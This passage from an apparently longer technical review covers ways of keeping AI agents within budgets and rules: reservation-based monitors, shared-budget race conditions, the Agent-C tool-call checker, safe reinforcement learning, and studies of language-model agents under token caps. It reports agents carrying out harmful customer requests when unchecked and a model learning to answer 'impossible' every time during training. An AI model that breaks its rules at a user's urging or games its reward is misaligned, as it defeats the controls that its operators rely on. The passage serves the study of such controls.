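2. **Reserve.** If spent + held + u is at most B, add u to the amount held. Otherwise, refuse the action.
3. **Run.** Let the action go ahead.
4. **Settle.** Subtract u from the amount held and add the actual cost c to the amount spent.

Reserving never takes spent + held above B, and settling changes that sum by c − u. If no action costs more than its bound, c − u is never positive, so the agent never exceeds its budget.

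Suppose that an archive search now costs between 1 and 3 dollars, depending on what it finds, and that the office agent has spent 44 of its 50 dollars. The monitor holds 3 dollars for the next search, which costs 1, bringing the total to 45. Another search costs 3 and brings the total to 48. The monitor refuses a third because it could bring the total to 51. This guarantees that the agent stays within its budget, but it leaves 2 dollars unspent even though the search might have cost only 1.

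Rate limits need the same care with time. If a message may take several minutes to go out, the monitor should count it from approval until ten minutes after delivery. A monitor that counted each message for only ten minutes after approval could stop counting a delayed message too early and let eleven messages arrive within ten minutes.

### Checking after the bill arrives

Many systems add up costs only after each action. If the limit is 50 dollars and the agent has spent 49, such a system still permits a search that costs 3, which brings the total to 52. The overspend can be almost as large as the cost of the most expensive action, or several times larger if many actions run at once.

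*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) uses a shield to protect a simulated computer network. The shield blocks costly actions only once a budget has run out, so the action that exhausts the budget can exceed it. The paper measures how often runs break their budgets rather than proving that none do.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested the difference on calls to language models, which providers charge for by the token (a word or part of a word). Khan's library reserves enough to cover the estimated input, with a safety margin, plus the longest answer the caller has allowed. The test agent was stuck in a loop of failed attempts, a common cause of the real overruns Khan has catalogued. It had a 2-cent cap and ran 30 times under each of six systems.

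Khan's library never exceeded the cap, while the other five systems exceeded it in all 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps or turns, which doesn't limit the cost of each one. The other two tracked spending, but only after each call returned. The model's answers barely varied between runs, so 30 runs are not much more informative than one. Khan therefore also ran the library 160 times at four levels of randomness, and it never exceeded the cap or wrongly refused a call.

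### Two sub-agents and one balance

Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks the balance before every action, a problem programmers call a *race condition*. Suppose two sub-agents each want a 2-dollar search when 3 dollars remain. Both read the balance before either has paid, so each concludes that its search fits, and together they spend 4 dollars.

One remedy is a *lock*, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. Another is to divide the budget among the sub-agents in advance. Khan compared these remedies with an unprotected version, using three sub-agents that each made one call. Amounts are in thousandths of a cent:

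| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Average spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, lock and reservation (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared balance, lock and reservation (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Each call cost 23, except in the Rust version with a lock, where Khan used a much shorter prompt. The reservation was 31 in every protected version. Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the balance before any had recorded a cost, and they spent 3 × 23 = 69.

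The three protected designs never overspent, but they did less work. With a lock, the first sub-agent reserved 31 and the others were refused, because two reservations come to 62, which is over the cap of 60. If the monitor had made them wait, a second call would have fitted, since 23 + 31 is 54. Splitting the 60 gave each sub-agent 20, which was too little to reserve a single call. A larger cap solved this problem.

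Khan's library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The library treats a budget as a value that a program can use only once. If a programmer copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after dividing it among sub-agents, the program doesn't compile. Khan translated the unprotected version into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

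The library's benefit is protection against programmers' mistakes, since a correctly written lock prevented overspending just as well. For a single agent, the library had no advantage over a four-line Python counter with the same estimates, which also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

### When the bound is too high or too low

Khan reports that the library's default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average ratio was 6.2 and the median 2.5. If an agent makes one call at a time, over-reserving matters mainly near the cap, because the unused part of each reservation comes back. It matters more when calls run in parallel. Ten parallel calls that each reserve 6 cents and cost 1 cent need 60 cents of available budget, although they will spend only 10.

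In a trial with Rig, a toolkit for building agents in Rust, an agent had 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the library blocked the other 18. An average call cost about 0.18 cents but reserved about 1 cent, so the agent had to stop with almost a fifth of its budget left.

More accurate estimates reduce this waste. An estimator that adapts to earlier calls lowered the median ratio to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly before each call lowered it to 1.0 to 1.1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

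An underestimate is more serious because it breaks the guarantee. Reasoning models produce hidden text before they answer. Customers pay for this text, but in the models Khan discusses, the limit on answer length doesn't cover it. Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer, so a call with a limit of 500 tokens could use 25,000 more that the monitor has not reserved.

Some providers let customers limit the hidden text separately, so a monitor can reserve enough money to cover all of it. At 15 dollars per million tokens, an allowance of 1,024 hidden tokens would take up about 1.5 cents of the 2-cent cap in Khan's comparison.

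The monitor also depends on accurate bills. If a provider reports less than it charges, the monitor returns too much of each reservation and lets the agent continue for too long. Khan simulated this with 1,000 runs for each level of under-reporting:

| Actual charge compared with reported charge | Runs over the cap | Average excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 0% |
| Twice as high | 666 | 14% |
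| Five times as high | 1,000 | 138% |
| Ten times as high | 1,000 | 354% |

When the true charge was five times the reported one, comparing the monitor's records with the true bill after every three calls cut the number of runs over the cap to 593 and the average excess to 23 per cent. A monitor can avoid relying on reported charges by never returning the unused part of a reservation, but with the default estimator the agent would then use up its budget several times faster.

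### Budgets for a whole family of processes

Real agents start other agents, lose connections and crash mid-task. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime system, limits quantities such as tool calls, tokens, bytes read and processor time. It keeps its accounts of these quantities in a database so that the accounts survive such failures.

The budgets form a hierarchy. When a process uses a resource, the system counts that use against the budgets of the process, the parent that started it, and so on up to the first process. Suppose a parent may make 100 tool calls and each of its two children may make 60. If one child makes 55 calls, the other can make at most 45, because every call also counts toward the parent's 100. An agent therefore can't get a larger budget by starting more sub-agents.

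Agent libOS distinguishes a quick check from a reservation. The quick check rejects an action that can't fit but sets nothing aside, so two processes could both pass it and then overspend together. A reservation records the maximum use before the action starts. What happens afterwards depends on what the system knows:

- If the action finished, the system charges the measured use.
- If the action certainly never started, the system releases the reservation.
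- If the action may have happened and no better measurement exists, the system charges the maximum.

The last rule matters when a connection drops after the agent sends a request. The provider may have done the work and charged for it, so releasing the reservation could hide real spending. For the same reason, Agent libOS doesn't automatically repeat the request when it restarts.

In Zhang's main test suite, the system completed all 33 tasks. It allowed none of 119 unauthorised effects and blocked none of 119 permitted ones. In a separate test with a real language model, all 12 workflows were safe and successful. Zhang lists files, shell commands and checkpoints among the things the main suite covers, but not budgets, so the results are only weak evidence that the budget accounting works.

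The design's token counts are not a record of money spent, because one logged call can involve several attempts. The design also can't count actions that bypass it. For example, if an agent has permission to run an outside program, that program may do things the system never records.

### Keeping enough to stop safely

So far, refusing an action has been safe because the office agent can always stop without causing harm. That is not true of a drone in the air or an agent halfway through moving a customer's data.

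Suppose a drone has 100 units of charge, uses 10 for each kilometre, and needs 5 to land at its base. A monitor that checks only the next kilometre lets it fly ten kilometres out, where it falls. The monitor should instead allow an action only if

spent + held + u + k ≤ B

where k is the most that the drone could need to get home and land after the action. After four kilometres, the drone has 60 units left and needs 45 to return. A fifth kilometre would leave it with 50 units when it needs 55, so the monitor refuses and the drone turns back.

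This is the same idea as Castellano and colleagues' smallest safe allowance, k*, applied by a monitor. It requires more information than a plain budget, because the log records only how much of the budget the drone has used. A designer has to supply how much the trip home will use, including the effect of a headwind. Rate limits can need a reserve too. If an agent must be able to raise an alarm, the monitor should reserve one of the agent's ten messages for it.

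### Rules about the order of tool calls

A safe ending can also depend on the order of actions. Agent-C, a system by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks such rules before a language-model agent uses a tool. A designer writes the rules with five basic terms:

| Term | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Before | The agent must identify a customer before it opens that customer's order |
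| After | If the agent opens a file, it must close the file later |
| Seq | The agent must use a certain resource and then dispose of it |
| Forall | The agent must never delete the main folder |
| Exists | The agent must create a certain record at some point |

Agent-C translates the rules and the log of past calls into logical formulas. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C uses a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The solver rejects the call if no continuation of the log after it could satisfy the rules. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and another forbids it to close the payroll file. The solver will reject a call to open the payroll file, because the agent would break a rule whether it then closed the file or left it open.

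If the solver rejects a call, the language model generates another. With models whose inner workings are accessible, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the text, while other models have to start the call again. But Agent-C can't force an agent to close a file. If the agent stops early, the system marks the run as ending in an error. The solver also doesn't account for tool failures, which may prevent the agent from reaching an ending that is possible in theory.

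Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The table shows results without and with Agent-C:

| Model | Tasks | Followed the rules | Also completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
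| GPT-5 | Airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |

The design guarantees full compliance, so the more informative result is that agents also completed more tasks. After a rejected call, the model could try again to find a permitted way forward. However, the checks increased the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

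For each setting, the team also wrote 17 tasks in which a customer tried to make the agent break the rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29 per cent of the shop tasks and 12 per cent of the airline tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task.

None of the five terms counts actions or adds up costs, so the language can't directly express "at most ten messages" or "at most 50 dollars". But its rules can refer to information that a tool provides. If the archive reports the remaining budget, a designer can require that at least 2 dollars remain before each search. The archive then tracks the spending, and Agent-C checks an ordinary condition on the current state.

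### Turning a budget into a limit for each step

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, designed a monitor that spreads a budget over the rest of a run. If R is the budget left before the current step and m is the number of steps left, including this one, the most that the step may cost is

τ = g × R/m

The factor g lies between 0 and 1. In Tomashevskiy's driving tests, it falls when traffic is dense or changes quickly. If the agent's chosen action would have a cost above τ, the monitor replaces it with a safer one.

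Tomashevskiy proves that the total stays within the budget if the step limits add up to no more than the budget. This condition is stricter than necessary, because with m steps left, the next step can use at most 1/m of the remaining budget, so the remaining budget never becomes negative. For example, with a budget of 2 and two steps, the first limit is 1. If the agent uses nothing at the first step, the second limit is 2. The limits add up to 3, but the agent can use at most 2 in total.

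The method suits small risks that build up over time better than occasional large purchases. Suppose the office agent has 50 dollars for 100 steps. Its first limit is 50 cents, which is too little for a 2-dollar search. Even if the agent spends nothing, the limit doesn't reach 2 dollars until after 75 steps. A monitor that reserved money from the total would allow the search immediately.

The guarantee also assumes that there is always an alternative action that uses little enough of the budget. A car boxed in by traffic may have no such option, however little of its budget remains. In the tests, the monitor picked the action with the lowest predicted risk.

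Tomashevskiy tested the monitor in four simulated driving environments, each with four levels of changing traffic. The cost measured how close the car came to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. Adding the monitor to a trained driving agent reduced the average collision rate by 92 per cent, from 0.082 to 0.007. The reduction ranged from 84 per cent at intersections to 96 per cent on a racetrack.

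These results show that replacing risky actions prevented collisions, but not that the budget was responsible. Tomashevskiy compared the monitor only with an agent that had no monitor, so one with a fixed limit for every step might have done as well. The reported measures are collisions, closeness to danger and minimum distance, which don't show whether the car stayed within its cumulative budget.

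## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Researchers can train an agent to stay within a budget without relying on a monitor. They mostly test such agents in simulation, where an agent can break a limit thousands of times without hurting anyone.

The tasks involve simple physical systems, and the researchers record the reward and the accumulated cost of each run. In one common task, a robot drives to a goal and incurs a cost for every step it spends inside a hazard area. In another, a motor swings a pendulum upright, and the cost of each step depends on the pole's angle θ from the vertical, in degrees:

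cost = 1 − |θ − 25|/50 for θ between −25 and 75, and 0 otherwise

Holding the pole exactly upright costs 0.5 per step, so a budget of 30 covers only 60 steps of doing the task perfectly.

### Good averages and bad runs

Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state and penalises overspending, with the aim of keeping every run within budget. Sootla and colleagues compared it with methods that limit only the average cost. *Lagrangian* methods learn a penalty weight for cost during training, while *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) builds the average limit into each update of the policy. Another method limits the average cost of the worst runs.

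The table shows costs during training for a robot that had to drive around a hazard to reach a goal, with a cost budget of 20. A 90th percentile of 52 means about one run in ten had a cost of 52 or more.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
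| Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Limit on the worst runs | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
| Sauté RL | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the average cost of an agent that ignores safety. Every method met this budget on average, including the one with no limit. But with CPO and the Lagrangian method, about a tenth of runs had a cost of at least 2.6 times the budget.

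With Sauté RL, at least 99 per cent of runs incurred no safety cost. The average over all runs was 0.19, so the few others must have averaged at least 19. In separate tests of the trained policies, a few runs exceeded the safety budget. The average reward was about 5 per cent lower than with CPO.

Single runs can differ greatly from the average even when only the starting position is random. In a double-pendulum task, CPO and the Lagrangian method learned to perform well from some starting positions while using a lot of the safety budget, and to use less of it from others. The average was within the limit, but many runs exceeded it.

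### Changing the budget after training

Sauté RL changes the simulated environment rather than the learning algorithm, so Sootla and colleagues could combine it with five existing algorithms. They also tested removing the remaining budget from the state. On the double pendulum, the agent then left part of its budget unused and performed much worse. On the single pendulum, performance fell only slightly. Every run started from nearly the same position and had used about the same amount of budget by any given step, so the agent could manage without knowing how much remained.

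The remaining budget also lets a designer change the limit after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, though a few runs overspent. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the new limits more reliably.

In *SCPO*, Mhamed and Gu (2023) also add the running cost to the state, but they reduce the reward for risky actions instead of adding a fixed penalty. Their agent learns the probability p that a run will stay within budget after each action, and multiplies the action's reward by pᵏ. If a risky action earns 200 but breaks the limit half the time, it counts for 100 with k = 1 and 12.5 with k = 4. The agent would therefore choose it over a safe action that earns 20 when k = 1, but not when k = 4. In four tasks with a simulated ball, this method had lower costs during training than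 CPO and three other safe-learning methods.

### Starting with a smaller budget

Sauté RL doesn't prevent an agent from exceeding its budget during training. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), introduced Simmer, which starts training with a small budget and gradually raises it to the real one. In the pendulum task, a controller raised the budget when costs were well below it and lowered it when they were too high. Fewer runs exceeded the budget than with Sauté RL alone, but violations still spiked at the start, which the team considers unavoidable for an agent that knows nothing about its environment.

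They also tried Simmer with an average budget on six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym. The budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Over all of training, cost per step was 22 to 30 per cent lower than with a strong Lagrangian method with a fixed budget of 25. Rewards were mostly similar, though they were 13 per cent lower in one driving task.

Much of this reduction in cost may be due to the smaller budgets. An agent that spent equal time at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25, and used each in full, would incur 30 per cent less cost than one that always used 25.

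In the follow-up, tracking the remaining budget also made learning more stable under an average budget, even though an optimal plan doesn't require it. On the pendulum, a Lagrangian method with the remaining budget in its state almost never exceeded the average limit, while the same method without it had trouble converging on a policy. This is probably because hazards are rare, and an agent that is given its remaining budget gets information about safety at every step instead of only after the run.

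### Pruning actions with recorded data

Some agents can't learn by trial and error because their mistakes would be too dangerous, but they can learn from records of past behaviour. Brahmanage and Kumar, in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), do this in three steps:

1. Ignore rewards and estimate Q(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s.
2. Rule out every action for which Q(s, a) is above the current budget δ.
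3. Learn which of the remaining actions earns the most reward.

The agent subtracts each cost from its budget as usual when nothing is random, but when outcomes are random, subtraction can leave it with no permitted action. Suppose an agent with a budget of 8 takes a zero-cost action that leads, with equal probability, to a state where the lowest-cost policy will cost 2 or to one where it will cost 10. The action is allowed because its lowest expected cost is 6, but in the second state the agent would need 10 and have only 8 left.

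Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update:

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ

where V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the agent in the example keeps its spare 2 and adds it to whatever the next state requires, which gives a new budget of 4 or 12. The average is still 8, but half of the runs may now cost 12. With random outcomes, the method therefore guarantees only an average budget.

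In tests on 38 simulated tasks, the method's average cost was within budget every time, and in 16 tasks it achieved a higher reward than any other method that stayed within budget on average. Individual results can still exceed the budget when the average does not. In one driving task, the average cost was 0.84 times the budget, with a spread of 0.54. That spread is too large for results that all lie between 0 and 1, so some must have been over budget.

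Brahmanage and Kumar also trained an agent on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, using a cost function that counted approaches within 555 metres of another vessel. In simulations of crowded traffic, the agent's rate of close approaches was 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the human captains, and it reached its destination in 88 per cent of runs. Another method reduced the rate to 11 per cent, but its agent never reached the destination. The other ships in the simulation repeated their recorded routes, so they could not react to the agent.

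### A budget for decisions

A budget can also limit how often a robot makes a decision. Most robots choose a new motor command at a fixed rate, even when standing still. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *TARC*, trained policies that choose a command and how many steps to hold it. If qₜ is 1 when the policy makes a decision at step t and 0 otherwise, the budget is

E[q₀ + γq₁ + γ²q₂ + …] ≤ K/(1 − γ)

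where K is the permitted share of steps. During training, a price per decision rises when the policy exceeds this budget and falls when it doesn't. Sukhija and colleagues call this a hard constraint, but it limits only an average over runs. It also gives most weight to early steps. With their discount factor of 0.97 for a four-legged robot, the first 100 steps, or two seconds, carry 95 per cent of the weight in the formula.

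In simulation, the four-legged robot's decision rate deviated from the target by less than 5 per cent on average for values of K from 0.3 to 0.7. When K was at least 0.6, its reward matched that of a robot that decided at every step, but it was lower when K was 0.3 or 0.4.

The team then tested policies on a real four-legged robot and a model car. These policies had trained with a fixed penalty for each decision instead of a budget. The robot made 365 decisions per 1,000 steps, 64 per cent fewer than one that decided at every step, and performed slightly better. It made about 17 decisions per second while standing and 50 when somebody pushed it.

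However, a fixed penalty on decisions gives little control over their rate. A penalty of 0.001 or less didn't reduce the number of decisions the four-legged robot made, while a penalty of 0.05 or more made its reward collapse. The penalty had almost no effect on the car's decision rate.

Making fewer decisions can be dangerous because a robot that is holding a command can't react to a push until its next decision. The longest hold in tests on the four-legged robot was a fifth of a second. Sukhija and colleagues point out that their method has no separate safety constraint, so the robot will react quickly to danger only if doing so increases its reward.

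### Learning a limit from examples

All these methods need a cost for each step, but sometimes people can recognise an unsafe run without being able to say how much each action contributed. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, assume that the only information is a label of "safe" or "unsafe" for each recorded run or part of a run. Their model estimates the probability that a run is safe as a product with one factor per step:

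P(safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each factor is between 0 and 1. A factor near 1 means the step did little harm, and a low factor means it probably broke the limit. The model also learns a short summary of the run so far, which the agent adds to its state in place of a running total. Since the product of the factors can never rise, the model can't represent steps that restore used budget.

Low and Kumar want at least 90 per cent of runs to be safe. To use standard methods, they require the average of log P(safe) to be at least log 0.9, which is stricter. For example, if 95 per cent of runs have a P(safe) of 1 and the rest have 0.1, the average probability is 95.5 per cent, but the average logarithm is below log 0.9.

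A script labelled runs as unsafe if their cost exceeded 25, a budget hidden from the agent. In eight robot tasks, the trained agents' average cost was between 11.3 and 24.1. A Lagrangian method that was given the true costs and budget averaged more than 25 in three of the tasks, although it usually earned more reward. Low and Kumar report average costs rather than the share of runs that stayed within budget. Since an average of 24.1 is compatible with many runs above 25, it is unclear whether the agents met the 90 per cent target.

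People may also find it easier to describe a limit in words. In *From Text to Trajectory* (2024), Dong, Zhu and colleagues trained the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator on pairs of runs and the written rules they broke. Under one rule, the agent starts with 10 health points, loses 3 each time it touches lava and must not die, so it has a budget of three touches.

The system converts the rule and the run into lists of numbers and predicts a violation when the lists are similar enough. It also assigns a cost to earlier steps that brought the agent closer to breaking the rule. In grid and navigation tasks, agents trained this way had violation rates as low as a quarter of those of agents trained with the true cost, with similar rewards.

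The learned cost worked better than the true one because it gave the agent a signal before a violation, while the true cost in these tests appeared only when the agent broke the rule. An agent that could see how many touches it had left might have gained some of the same advantage.

### From "almost surely" to a measured rate

In the pendulum task, no test run with Sauté RL exceeded the budget, and Sootla and colleagues describe the policies as safe with probability one. For each algorithm, they tested five trained policies 100 times each. Even if all 500 runs were independent, a true failure rate of 0.6 per cent would still produce no failures about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million runs without a failure. The evidence is weaker still for a newly trained policy, because they tested only five policies.

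Sauté RL's guarantee also assumes an infinite penalty and an optimal policy, so it may not hold for a trained neural network. A network tends to output similar actions for similar states, so it may act almost the same with a little budget left as with none.

Raising the penalty doesn't reliably keep runs within the safety budget. On the double pendulum, fewer runs exceeded the budget as the penalty rose from 0 to 100, but some violations returned at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the penalties were far larger than the ordinary cost of each step, which was between 0 and 1.

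A failure rate from a simulation also applies only to the situations the simulation produces. Sootla and colleagues kept the hazards in their driving tasks in the same places because random placement could have made some runs impossible to complete safely. A real robot may face situations it cannot get through safely, and its sensors may not detect every hazard.

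## Experiments with language-model agents under a budget

A designer can state a language-model agent's budget in its instructions, for example "you may use 1,532 tokens". In 2026, researchers tested whether such a sentence helps, whether agents can predict their own resource use, and whether training makes them better at keeping to a budget.

### Telling an agent its budget

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a placebo-controlled trial with agents that repair faulty programs. The agent read a short program, wrote a complete new version, was told how many hidden tests that version passed, and tried again, up to ten times. The study had 5,835 runs. In its main part, a compressed open model with 30 billion parameters attempted each of 136 Python tasks four times under each of five conditions.

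In three of the conditions, a program enforced a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Before each call, it reserved enough tokens for the next input plus 512 for the output.

| Cap enforced | Sentence added to the instructions | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Yes | Neutral | 60.7% | 992 |
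| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

With no added sentence, the cap reduced the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens per solved task to about a twelfth. Most of the saving came from runs that were making no progress. Of the 544 runs with neither a cap nor an added sentence, 136 continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these runs must account for most of the tokens used.

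The budget sentence gave the cap and said that both input and output counted toward it. When the cap was enforced, agents given this sentence had a solve rate 4.4 points higher than agents given no added sentence. Without a placebo for comparison, researchers would have concluded that telling agents their budget helps them.

But any extra sentence can change what a language model writes, so Nabi and colleagues gave other agents a neutral sentence of the same length, which mentioned only that the task belonged to a batch of automated repair evaluations. This raised the success rate by 7.2 points. The success rate with the budget sentence was 2.8 points lower than with the neutral one (95 per cent confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). Under a tighter cap of about one attempt, it was 4.2 points lower (−8.1 to −0.2). The budget information therefore gave no detectable benefit and may have done slight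 harm.

Showing agents their remaining tokens at every turn didn't help either. They solved 58.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 58.7 per cent for agents that saw a neutral line instead. An agent needs to know its remaining tokens to plan well under a hard budget, but the model had not been trained to use that information.

The budget sentence also did little to limit token use when nobody enforced the cap. Agents without an enforced cap used 9,281 tokens per run on average, about six times their stated budget, and 121 of the 544 runs reached the hidden ceiling.

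The level of the cap mattered much more than the wording. On a separate set of 18 tasks, agents solved 63.0 per cent with enough tokens for one attempt, 70.8 per cent with enough for two and 82.4 per cent with enough for four.

There are several reasons not to extend these results to all agents:

- The team tried only one neutral sentence in the main trial. It mentioned evaluation, which may itself have changed the model's behaviour.
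- The tasks left little to ration. An agent that can afford two attempts at a short program has fewer choices than the office agent with its free and paid searches.
- An agent cannot easily count its own tokens. A limit on searches or messages might be easier to follow.
- The second model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 11.1 per cent of tasks without a cap and none under any cap, so it provides no evidence about the value of knowing the budget.

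Nabi and colleagues had planned to test a leading commercial model on larger software projects, but they had no budget for it.

### Predicting the rest of the bill

An agent that could foresee its costs could give up on a hopeless task or ask for more money in time. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this ability in five leading models of the time: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The agents worked in four environments:

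- **Sokoban**, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
- **Search-R1**, which requires several searches to answer a question, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- **SWE-bench**, which consists of real software problems, with a limit of 160 turns.
- **Warehouse**, a simulated business with separate budgets for money, time and storage space.

The team first recorded each agent doing a task without a budget constraint. It then replayed the recording up to each turn and asked the same model how many more resources the task would use. The model could answer with a range from L to H or say that the task couldn't be finished within the budget. Because the model was asked afterwards, the resources it used to make predictions weren't counted as part of the task.

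If the run succeeded and the true remaining cost was R, the score for a range was

max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an agent went on to use another 1,000 tokens. A prediction of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A prediction of 500 to 1,500 includes the actual number but scores zero because the range is too wide, and 600 to 900 scores zero because it excludes the actual number. Declaring a run impossible also scores zero if the run succeeds.

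The models' ranges contained the true cost at most 50.2 per cent of the time, for Gemini in the warehouse, and never for Qwen in Search-R1. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it.

Success at a task did not guarantee accurate cost predictions. On the software problems, Opus succeeded most often, in 71.9 per cent of runs, but its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 30.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.8 per cent of runs, and its ranges contained the true cost 44.3 per cent of the time.

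The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. The rate of these predictions fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Late warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a program had stopped each run at the first prediction of "impossible":

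| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 183 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 190 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 50 |

A false alarm is a single prediction of "impossible" during a run that went on to succeed. Stopping runs at these predictions would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

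These averages combine environments with very different results. The warehouse produced 545 of the 562 false alarms and the largest savings, up to 90.9 per cent. On the software problems, the models saved between 7 and 51 per cent with no false alarms. In Search-R1, where runs were short, three of the five models saved nothing. The savings exclude the tokens used to make the predictions, so a system that asked for a prediction at every turn would save less.

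The models used little or no step-by-step reasoning, and their replies were at most 800 tokens long. More reasoning might improve the predictions, but it would also take more compute.

Training on examples helped a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, mostly with judging whether a run could still succeed. In Sokoban, its accuracy on this yes-or-no question rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. The share of its ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5 to 47 per cent after additional reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed, in some cases because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. Models trained in one environment kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score in another.

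### Training agents to follow a stated budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained two small open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to work within whatever budget their instructions stated. Most of the tests used AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps such as a music player and a payment service. The budget limited the agent's steps, its calls to the apps or the tokens it wrote. A second environment, BabyAI, is a grid world with a budget of turns.

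Each agent learned to manage one resource in one environment. At the start of a training run, the team drew one of six budgets at random. The agent's instructions included its total and remaining budget at every turn, so they contained the enlarged state that the theory requires.

The team compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. Let R be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 otherwise, let u be its spending divided by its budget, and let v be 1 if it overspends and 0 otherwise. The relative overspend is o = max(0, u − 1), and σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

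| Name | Reward | Solved task at 1.5 times the budget | Average gap to the best, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | R − ½ min(o, 1) − Λv | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.9 |
| Gate | R(1 − v) | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, u/2) | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2o) | 0.54 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(u − 1)) | 0.27 | 4.3 |
| Exp-Mag | R × e⁻²ᵒ | 0.37 | 4.3 |
| Gate-Neg | R(1 − v) − v | −1 | 6.0 |
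| Rate | R − Λv | 0 to 1 | 7.5 |
| Trunc | R, but the run stops at the budget | Not possible | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | R − ½ min(o, 1) | 0.75 | 14.0 |

The last column compares methods by the share of tasks that agents solved within budget. The team measured how far each method fell short of the best one at each budget, then averaged the gaps.

The Lagrange multiplier Λ in Rate and Dual rises when more than 5 per cent of runs exceed the budget and falls when fewer do. Its ceiling is 1 for Rate and ½ for Dual. Each budget has its own multiplier, so an agent cannot make up for exceeding tight budgets by keeping to generous ones.

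Gate did better than Trunc, although both give no reward for a task that the agent solves over budget. Under Gate, the run continues past the limit, so the agent can learn from what it did after that point. Linear-Mag probably did worst because its penalty is too weak. A solved task earns at least 0.5 however much the agent overspends, while a failure within budget earns nothing.

Dual also penalises larger overspends more heavily, which helps when every attempt goes over budget. The learning algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget. If all eight overspend, Gate gives them all zero and the agent learns nothing from the comparison, while Dual still favours the attempts that overspent least.

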